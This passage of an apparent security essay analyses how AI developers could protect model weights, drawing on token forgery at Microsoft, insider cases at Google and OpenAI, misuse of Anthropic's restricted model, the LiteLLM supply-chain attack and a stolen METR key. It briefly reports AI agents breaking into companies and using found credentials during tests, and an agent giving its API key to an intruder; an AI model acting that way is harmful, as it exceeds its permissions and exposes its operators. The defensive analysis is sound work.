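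**Storage that requires more than a token.** Some cloud storage already works this way in part. According to the Board, Amazon Web Services gives each customer's users and roles unique keys and ties every signed request to a specific action, and Oracle requires each customer to sign requests with its own key pair. A forged token from another company's identity provider is useless there on its own. Many companies undo this protection by letting employees exchange a single sign-on token for a cloud role, so a forged token can again lead to access. Administrator accounts need the same protection, because anyone who can rewrite the storage rules can bypass them. The developer would have to manage its weight storage through a few separate administrator accounts that don't log in through the identity provider, which would make changes slower.

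**Independent logs.** The State Department's log came from Microsoft, the company whose key was stolen. The log worked because the intruder couldn't read mail without creating entries. A developer is better off recording reads of the weights at its own gateway and keeping the records where no account from the provider can delete them. It can then check each read for a matching login, as Microsoft's investigators did, since a forged token has none.

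Most of the expense is staff time. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the mailbox log in detail and that smaller ones would find it hard. Logs for weight storage should be easier to analyse. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 reads a day come from servers on a fixed list and 20 come from people. An analyst could check each of those 20 reads, which nobody could do for a department's mail. As with alerts on bulk copying, the comparison has to happen before the gateway releases the file.

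### Is a large provider still safer than a home-made system?

Most developers would choose a large provider such as Microsoft to run their login, and for the login itself they are probably right. Microsoft fixed the flaw Mollema found for all its customers in three days, which few companies have the staff to do. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login covers 99.97% of its own pairs of users and devices. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Joyce, who sat on the Board, writes that he has seen significant effort by Microsoft to clear out old systems. OpenAI's case also supports using an outside provider, because the login system that let a forum expose ChatGPT accounts was OpenAI's own.

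Practical 365 notes that Mollema's flaw, which received the top severity score of 10.0, went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security programme Microsoft announced in November 2023. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having met their targets. Microsoft says one of the programme's goals is stateful checking to detect forged tokens, a method Google had largely adopted before the 2023 intrusion.

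Two further flaws came to light in 2026. In August Microsoft disclosed one that could have let an outsider run code inside Entra ID without logging in. An early report, Help Net Security's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* (2026), described it as under attack, but Microsoft changed its notice a day after publication to say that nobody had exploited it, according to @IT's *Entra IDにCVSS 10.0の脆弱性 認証不要でコード実行の恐れ、必要な対策は？* (2026). A Microsoft engineer had found the flaw. Intruders did exploit the other one, using a monitoring service to read customers' configuration details and the email addresses of technical contacts, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026). They got no tokens or keys. Microsoft introduced that flaw on 23 July and noticed it on 9 November.

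A large provider is also a much more valuable target, because its signing key protects the systems of many customers at once. A capable state actor will spend years trying to get that key, but would not spend as long attacking one company's private login server. A home-made system attracts less of that effort, but it probably has more mistakes, and fewer people are looking for them.

A developer can use an outside provider for login and also put its own gateway in front of the weights. Suppose the provider has a 1 percent chance a year of a failure that lets someone forge tokens, and the developer's gateway has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that the same attacker could use. Replacing the provider with the gateway raises the risk from 1 percent to 10 percent. Requiring both lowers it to 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 percent, if the two fail independently. The gateway can be small, since it has to recognise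 perhaps thirty people and answer one kind of request.

The two checks won't be fully independent, because the same administrators may run both from the same laptops. As with Bybit's signers, most of the remaining risk could then come from what the checks share, and the developer would gain more by giving the gateway separate administrators and machines than by improving its code.

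## Google and OpenAI: employees who already had a valid login

Unlike the intruders at Microsoft, who needed a signing key to impersonate users, an insider already has legitimate access to a company's systems. He logs in with his own security key, and the identity provider correctly confirms who he is.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, is charged in the same city with secretly recording conversations at the company. He has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. Neither man was charged with taking model weights.

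### Linwei Ding's year of uploads

Ding joined Google in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the machines Google uses to train AI models. According to the indictment, he uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports.

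Prosecutors said he tried to avoid detection by copying the material into Apple's Notes application, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Monitoring software often recognises a confidential document by its label or by a fingerprint of the file, and a new PDF lacks the label and has a different fingerprint. Uploading to Google's own cloud may also have helped him, because such an upload from Google's network looks fairly ordinary.

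Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in 2024 and more than 1,000 in a revised indictment a year later. At trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. The pages included designs for Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). A thousand files in 346 days is about three a day, probably no more than an engineer on such a project would open for work.

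Around June 2022, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies as Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which said in its publicity that it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company.

Google noticed him uploading files in December 2023, more than 18 months after the uploads began. He told an internal investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google soon learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference, and the FBI searched his house and his cloud account. By then he had also downloaded the material to his personal computer. A rule that blocked uploads from work computers to any personal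 account, whatever the file looked like, would have stopped him from copying the files this way.

The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, meaning theft to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

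Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of sanctioned entities at five. He was sentenced more than four years after the first upload, and a court cannot remove the knowledge of anyone else who has read the files.

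### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested Alfozan, an OpenAI employee, on 9 October, and the company fired him.

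This account comes mostly from prosecutors' filings, which no jury has yet tested. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He had no authority to attend meetings in that room. The room had no camera at the time, but nearby cameras showed him close to it nearly a dozen times in September. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) also reports that an unattended bag in another room contained his wallet and a similar recorder.

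Prosecutors also say he searched for information with Codex, which employees could use on internal material. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, he repeatedly asked about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he allegedly asked for internal context on the meeting, such as Slack messages. He also tried to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

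A 23 November filing describes hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI during September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that he appears to have uploaded some to Dropbox and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership. If the filing is right, much of the recording happened before the device that staff found is thought to have been installed, so he must have used another device or placed this one earlier.

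The motive is in dispute. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, a member of the Saudi royal family encouraged him by WhatsApp to join an AI project in the kingdom, and he replied that he would not leave before his shares vested. The job offer alone does not show that anyone ordered him to spy. His lawyers deny covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

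The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. Prosecutors said in mid-November that they knew of no evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft, but told the court on 24 November that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, Alex Tse, released him on a $1 million bond that day, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* gives 20 January as the trial date, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

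OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The recorder needed no login, but the alleged searches did, and the login worked as designed for them, as it had when Ding opened Google's documents.

### The thief, the recruit and the impostor

Ding was a thief, an employee who takes what his job lets him open for his own profit. A recruited employee acts for an outsider who pays or threatens him. In an earlier case, the US Department of Justice alleged that Saudi officials rewarded two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with cash, a luxury watch and other benefits for private information about users. Some of those users had criticised the royal family. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022, and the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a later re-sentencing. A government can also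 threaten an employee's relatives at home, in which case she may have no wish to harm her employer.

An impostor gets hired under a false identity. The best-known examples are North Korean technical workers who apply for remote jobs abroad with stolen or borrowed identities, mainly to earn money for the state. An accomplice in the country where the worker claims to live often receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home so the worker can control it from elsewhere.

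A security key does little against this arrangement. If the company mails the key with the laptop, the accomplice can touch it whenever the worker needs to log in. Sending the PIN by another channel doesn't help, because the impostor controls that channel too. The login correctly shows that someone has the key issued to that employee. The company made its mistake before it issued the key, when it believed the applicant was the person in the documents.

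Better identity checks therefore help most against impostors. Staff can compare the applicant's face with the passport and hand over the laptop and key in person. Regular days in the office make it harder for one person to do the interview and another to do the job. A fingerprint recorded in front of company staff ties a key to its owner more closely than a PIN, which the owner can share, but only if the device won't let the owner add someone else's fingerprint later.

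Ding's office badge had the same weakness as a lent PIN, because the entry system at Google's building recorded the card, not the person carrying it. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned his badge there several times so that Ding would appear to be at work. ABC News dates this to the week of his interview with the investigator, while Mint says he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

The controls that limit other insiders also apply to an impostor who later steals files or works for a foreign service. But Ding was not an impostor, so even a perfect identity check would only have confirmed to Google who he was.

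### How much an OpenAI employee could read

The damage an insider can do depends on how much an ordinary account can access. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Anyone with access to the repository that Hacktron's researchers reached in July could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and in Slack. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified.

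The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but they offer less protection now that an AI agent can read the material and answer questions about it. An employee can now learn what another team is doing without finding the right folder or understanding the code in it. The agent should therefore have access only to what the person asking is entitled to see, and companies should review permissions that seemed harmless when nobody had time to use them.

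OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the main repository does not contain the weights or all of its code, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the people Reuters interviewed agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

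These accounts can be true at the same time, because the complaints concern code and research documents, while OpenAI's answer concerns the weights. The interviewees were anonymous and some of their complaints are years old, so their account is better evidence of how OpenAI used to work than of what an employee can open today. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim about its separate repositories.

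In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an internal memo that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He sent the memo to some board members after an outsider had broken in and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder saw only Slack channels open to the whole company, but those may have been enough for someone seeking ideas.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

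*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Unlike a set of weights, an insight usually cannot be isolated as a single digital object. It exists in code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads, and a few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to pass it on. The report identifies 44 ways to attack insights and concludes that computer security alone cannot protect them.

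Model weights are much harder to photograph than a short document. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had a photograph of a confidential term sheet, and one photograph is enough for a page. A screen showing 5,000 characters of hexadecimal code displays 2,500 bytes, so capturing a 1-terabyte weight file would take 400 million photographs, or more than 12 years at one a second. A denser pattern on the screen would reduce the number, but the photographer would also need permission to display the file.

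Most jobs don't require reading the weight file, but researchers need to know the methods they are supposed to improve. Even a large developer with thousands of inference servers can record which machines hold a copy of the weights and refuse requests from any others. It cannot keep a similar record of where ideas go when employees discuss them in conversation.

To protect insights, RAND mainly recommends compartmentalization, which means dividing sensitive knowledge among groups so that few people have all of it. The report proposes five levels of protection, one for each class of attacker. The lowest two mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal classification and controls on insiders, and the highest two may require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and need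 government support.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve such treatment. That is sensible, since a technique that competitors are about to publish isn't worth protecting in an isolated building. A developer can start by protecting its weights, where a few controls achieve a good deal, without deciding how secretive its research should be.

### Controls for people who belong inside

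The table compares the main controls by the kind of insider they work against.

| Control | Thief | Recruited or coerced employee | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Most employees have nothing to take | Fewer people worth recruiting, but more pressure on each | New remote staff can't reach the weights |
| Two-person authorization | He needs an accomplice | She has a reason to refuse | He needs an accomplice with a real job |
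| Interface that returns only results | No file to copy | No file to hand over | No file to copy |
| Monitoring of reads and copies | Works if it blocks the transfer | The same | The same, and may reveal remote control of the laptop |
| Vetting | Little, if the motive arises later | May reveal debts, payments or threats | Strong, if done in person |

Reducing the number of people with access is the cheapest of these measures. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 0.1 percent, that chance is about 63 percent for 1,000 people and 3 percent for 30. The actual reduction in risk is probably smaller, because a foreign intelligence service will concentrate on the 30.

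Two-person authorization suits weights much better than documents, since nobody could have approved every document that Ding opened. It also helps against recruitment in a way that the Bybit arithmetic doesn't capture, because an employee under threat can truthfully say that she can't deliver the file alone, which makes her less useful to threaten. The approver should come from another team, since a close colleague is more likely to approve as a favour.

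An insider who can only use an interface that returns test scores or a model's answers never receives the weights file. For the few people who work on the servers themselves, the company can limit how much data leaves through their accounts. At 1 gigabyte per day, one person would need 1,000 days to copy a 1-terabyte file. In 346 days, the length of Ding's uploads, that person would get about a third of the file, which is not a working model. Twenty people working together would still need 50 days.

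The same limit does not protect ideas. Antena 3 reports that prosecutors found more than 160 hours of recordings on Alfozan's laptop. If people spoke throughout at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would be about 1.4 million words, or roughly 9 megabytes, which is less than a hundredth of one day's allowance.

Monitoring caught Ding late. Theft of weights is easier to detect, because a thief who renames, converts or encrypts the file still has to move about as many bytes, although he can split them among many small transfers. Alerts therefore need to track each person's total transfers over weeks as well as single transfers. The logs also need a reviewer who isn't a friend of the employee being monitored and who can't delete them alone.

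To protect conversations, a company has to search rooms and decide who may book or enter them. OpenAI found the recorder during a routine room check, according to Antena 3, and says it used its own models to trace the device to an employee. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of submitting prompts to an AI chatbot to program the recorder, so AI may have helped both to program the device and to trace it.

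Vetting at hiring would probably have revealed little about either man. Ding had been at Google for about three years when the uploads began, and prosecutors mention no criminal record for Alfozan. Good pay is no guarantee either, since Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and received $2.2 million in shares when he joined. A company can recheck staff who have access to weights every year or two and require them to declare outside jobs and investments. Ding would presumably have lied on such a form, but a search for his name in Chinese company records might have found Zhisuan.

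### What the controls cost, and whom they make suspect

The objection AI companies feel most directly is that security slows research. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leading companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A researcher who has to wait a day for permission to run an experiment may lose a week of work after a few such delays, and competitors may not wait. The objection is strong where ideas are concerned, and RAND expects its higher security levels to restrict ordinary research substantially.

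The objection about delay is much weaker for weights, because most researchers can keep working through an interface and only the few people who need to move the file are delayed. If a company moves weights to a new place twice a week and each approval takes a colleague 30 minutes, it spends about 52 hours a year on approvals. Building the interface takes far more work, but the company does most of it only once.

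A culture of secrecy can also harm research and safety. AI research grew out of universities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of the openness of academic work because it attracts staff and helps them combine ideas. People who can't see each other's work repeat mistakes and may miss a safety problem in another team's model. A company can reduce these problems by restricting a short list of insights and leaving the rest open, though someone has to keep the list short. It can also give safety reviewers wider access to results than to files.

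The hardest objection concerns foreign employees. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the OpenAI case an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications" on the day the complaint became public. The complaint did not state what Alfozan wanted with the recordings, and five weeks later prosecutors still knew of no evidence that he had spied. The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026) quotes William Pernik, Alfozan's lawyer at the time, saying the allegations seemed "wholly out of character". Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and any Saudi who joined the company now would have good reason to worry about how colleagues see them.

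A company can reply that the best controls for weights, such as two-person authorization and output limits, apply to all employees wherever they were born. A complete log can also clear an innocent employee whom others suspect. These controls are a better defence than excluding certain nationalities, which would lose many good researchers and still miss a citizen whose debts make them vulnerable to bribery. US law also generally forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin.

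The reply is weaker at the security levels RAND proposes against the most capable states. Intensive vetting includes questions about relatives abroad, foreign travel and foreign contacts, which weigh far more heavily on immigrants than on people whose families have always lived in one country. A developer can reduce the problem by vetting only the thirty or so people who can reach the weight servers, and by giving anyone it turns down equally good work elsewhere in the company. Some people will still lose a job they would have done honestly, and the company will seldom know which ones.

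## Anthropic and its suppliers, 2026: access through other companies' software

An AI company can vet its own employees, but it also relies on other firms' contractors and software. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a restricted Anthropic model through a supplier's systems. In October, a security startup reached some of Anthropic's internal records through flaws in ordinary business software. Nobody has reported that either group obtained weights. Among outside software, the packages that programmers install in large numbers are probably the most likely route to weights, because they also run on the servers that load a model.

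### April: outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to The Next Web, the company withheld the model from general release because of its ability to attack computer systems, and planned to let a limited number of companies test it. *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day and kept using the model regularly, though not for hacking. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

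The group needed both an account with some access to Anthropic's systems and the model's online address. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which also cites Bloomberg. The group made an "educated guess" at the address based on how Anthropic names the addresses of its other models, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026). Fortune and Tom's Hardware trace some of the group's knowledge of this naming to data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that provides training data to AI companies.

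Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the supplier's environment or of any effect on its core systems. The intended permissions of the contractor's account are not public. If the reports are right, the account was genuine, so a security key would have made no difference. Mythos was protected partly because outsiders didn't know its address, but someone who has seen a few similar addresses can guess the next one. A better safeguard is for the server to check every request against a list of accounts entitled to use the model, and to refuse outsiders even if they have the right address.

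The forum members could send questions to Mythos and read its answers, but the weights stayed on servers they did not control. Anthropic could record their questions and cut them off once it knew which account they were using, but it could do neither if someone stole the weights. Still, Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what people might do with it, and people can misuse it without having the weights.

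A supplier can lose the weights only if it has access to them. A firm that rates a model's answers needs only the interface. A cloud company that runs the model for its own customers may hold a complete copy. If it does, the developer also has to worry about that company's employees, login system and software.

### October: Cathedral's agents and the business software

Cathedral sells AI security tools to American companies and government agencies. Its founders are former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. In early October, according to Inc. Russia, Cathedral told Anthropic that its researchers had gained access to Anthropic's internal systems. The researchers were working under Anthropic's bug bounty program. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and most of what is public comes from other outlets'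 summaries of the Post's article.

Cathedral and Anthropic broadly agree on how Cathedral got in. Cathedral used flaws in business software that many companies, including Anthropic, use for sales and administration, and its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. Anthropic also says Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

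The sources differ on what changed between the failure and the success. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that human researchers failed and AI agents then succeeded, while 凤凰网 describes only a change of target. It is therefore unclear how much the agents contributed. They may have done quickly what a human team would have done in a week after turning to the weaker software.

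The companies disagree about what Cathedral reached. Cathedral's draft lists meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic describes a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, containing business contacts at some customers and partners and basic user account records. BigBang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the items on Cathedral's list. The two descriptions could still fit the same systems, since salaries are personnel records.

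Cathedral and Anthropic also disagree about what the intrusion means. Cathedral describes a serious gap between new attack methods and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the bounty's rules and did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted practice. Each has an interest in its version. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks, and three federal agencies have hired it. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

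Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's request and thought its findings were significant. He said that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a hard problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. His view deserves more weight than either company's because he had seen the draft and was not a party to the dispute.

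Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, the code of its AI systems or the weights. Cathedral's own list supports this indirectly, because a startup that wanted attention would hardly have left out the weights. But Cathedral says it deliberately limited its access, so its report can't show how far a less restrained intruder would have got. The same is true of Hacktron's report on OpenAI.

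Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company says it shut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. The suppliers' names and the details of the flaws are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a patch, a narrower permission or a different product would have stopped Cathedral. Whatever the flaw, narrower permissions for each application would have limited the damage, as they do for a chatbot's token like Drift's.

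### How the attackers altered LiteLLM

A package is ready-made code that programmers add to their own software. Python programmers get most of their packages from a public index called PyPI. Installing a package runs its authors' code with the permissions of whoever installs it, and most packages also install others.

Criminals can use stolen publishing credentials to spread malware from one programmer to the next. In September 2025 a worm known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. It searched each infected computer for credentials and used any that could publish packages to release infected versions of that programmer's own work. Hundreds of packages were soon infected. A related attack in May 2026 altered over 170 npm packages and the official Python package of the AI developer Mistral, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

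LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many AI companies' models through one interface. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company that makes LiteLLM, give their understanding of how somebody altered the package in March 2026. Mandiant is helping them investigate.

1. LiteLLM's developers tested and released their software on CircleCI, and every step of that process ran in one shared environment. One step checked the code with Trivy, a free security scanner. The script always fetched the newest version of Trivy, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows.
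2. Attackers had already put malicious code into Trivy. When the scan ran, this code could read the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish releases. These were long-lasting machine credentials, stored where any step could find them.
3. On 24 March the attackers published version 1.82.7 on PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They uploaded both directly. The project's public source code never contained the malicious lines.
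4. Computers that asked for the newest LiteLLM installed one of these versions. In 1.82.7 the malicious code ran only when a program loaded the affected part. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that merely installing 1.82.8 was enough.
5. The code searched the computer for secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

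The malware looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other servers), database passwords, saved settings, command history and cryptocurrency wallets. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), if it found a token for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers, it read every secret stored in that group and then tried to install a back door on each server. FutureSearch, a company that used LiteLLM, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. One of its engineers noticed the malware because a bug made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. He had not chosen to install LiteLLM, which came with an add-on in his code editor.

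LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI is the better source because it ran the index and timed each step. It counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, one would expect about 258,000 (152 × 1,700), so roughly 46 percent of installations took whatever version was newest. The number of victims is smaller than the number of downloads, since one build server may download a package many times a day.

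Companies that had pinned the version they used were safe. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image, for instance, used pinned packages, so it never fetched the altered ones. In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the attack may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations.

### Mercor, one of the victims

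Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). On 31 March Mercor confirmed a breach connected with LiteLLM. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) calls Mercor the first organisation to admit publicly that the attack had hit it.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have more than 4 terabytes of Mercor's data and put it up for auction. SecurityWeek reported that the group listed source code, video interviews, passwords and keys, but Mercor had not confirmed this. The Record gives a smaller figure of hundreds of gigabytes. If the larger figure is right, the intruders copied more than four times the size of the 1-terabyte model in the earlier example, and Mercor did not stop the transfer. How they got from a stolen credential to the data is not public.

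Mercor's customers worried about their training methods as well as about personal data. Meta paused its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The forum members reached Mythos exactly two weeks after the altered LiteLLM release. If the reports about the Mercor data are right, the compromise of a security scanner spread through two other companies and helped outsiders use one of the most restricted AI models in the world. Nobody seems to have planned this, since the hackers who stole Mercor's data and the forum members who guessed the address were separate groups, according to Fortune.

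### Why machine credentials matter most for weights

What this kind of malware can steal depends on where someone installs the package. The table shows typical cases.

| Computer | Credentials the malware is likely to find | What they open |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's laptop | SSH keys, saved cloud tokens | Whatever her role permits, until the tokens expire |
| Build server | Credentials for releasing software | The chance to change code that runs elsewhere |
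| Gateway that passes requests to models | API keys, which identify a paying program to a model's developer | Use of the models |
| Training or inference server | The server's own machine credential | The weights |

LiteLLM mostly runs on gateways, so a thief would usually get API keys from it. But if a developer runs its gateway and inference servers in the same Kubernetes cluster, the malware's attempt to read every secret in the cluster could also expose the credentials in the last row.

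In a common cloud set-up, the program that loads the model on an inference server reads the weights from storage using a temporary credential. It gets the credential from a local address on that server, called the metadata service, which issues one to any program on the server that requests it. Malware in one of the server's packages can therefore get a credential the same way. The LiteLLM malware queried metadata services on the machines it infected.

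Security keys and colleagues' approvals cannot protect this step because servers restart at night and by the hundred. Logs also help less with servers than with people. In the earlier example of 50,000 reads a day by servers and 20 by people, an analyst could examine all 20, but the reads of a thief with a server's credential would be among the 50,000.

Malware on an inference server may not need the credential, because the weights are already in the server's memory and often on its disk. If the malware has enough rights on the machine, it can copy them from there without the storage system recording an extra read.

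AI models can use exposed credentials too. Semafor reports that OpenAI's agents broke into at least five companies during testing in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini used credentials it found in a public repository during tests in May.

### The key stolen from METR

In March 2026, a thief stole a machine credential from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR requires strong authentication for its central login system, but the thief did not have to pass it (METR 2026).

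One of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server and controlled them through a web page protected by a Google login. An AI had written much of the page's code, and a bug in that code silently disabled the login, leaving the page open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for AI-related words. He then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent gave it to him.

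He used the key for three weeks to run public models. The usage would have cost about $600,000 if the developer had not given METR free credits. METR didn't notice because its own tests use a lot of credits and often produce strange errors. There was also no bill, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

The stolen key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive, so the loss was small for a group that also has access to unreleased models. But the same conditions that hid this theft would hide the use of a stolen credential for model weights, because servers read weights in large amounts and retry after failures, and nobody gets an invoice for those reads.

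In May, hackers tried to get into METR by several routes at once. They tried lists of stolen passwords, phished staff, attempted to obtain delegated tokens and scanned new services for flaws, using AI agents for much of the work. METR believes they wanted money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. It found no sign that they had reached any private data, although they had briefly probed a service with a flaw that exposed some private data. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw.

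### Pinned and reviewed packages

A company can pin its packages by recording the exact version of each one and a fingerprint of its contents, so that its computers refuse anything else. PyPI warns that version numbers without fingerprints aren't enough. Pinning protected the users of LiteLLM's official image, and it would have protected LiteLLM itself, whose compromise began with an unpinned scanner.

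Somebody still has to update the list eventually, and may do so while an altered release is available. PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, a rule against installing any release less than, say, three days old. The altered LiteLLM was available for two and a half hours, and an altered version of another package, telnyx, for 3 hours and 42 minutes. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both.

The cooldown works only if someone else finds the malware first. Here FutureSearch found it because a programming mistake crashed a computer. A careful attacker would test his code, collect credentials quietly, and perhaps wait a month before using them. A cooldown also delays fixes to legitimate software, and Hacktron's attack on OpenAI's forum relied on an outdated library. Tools such as Dependabot, which proposes updates automatically, sensibly skip the cooldown for security fixes by default, but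 this relies on someone labelling the fixes correctly.

Reviewing the code is slower and finds different problems. A reviewer who had read LiteLLM's public source code in March would have found nothing wrong, because the attackers changed only the published package. Similarly, the file in Safe's storage differed from its source code. Reviewers have to examine the package that the computer will install, or compare it with the source. LiteLLM did this for its older releases after the attack.

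Few companies can read all the code they install, but an AI developer can read all the code on its weight servers if it installs few packages there. An inference server needs little beyond the code that runs the model, while a researcher's laptop may need hundreds of packages. Researchers should therefore not be able to add packages to the weight servers on their own.

### Isolated builds

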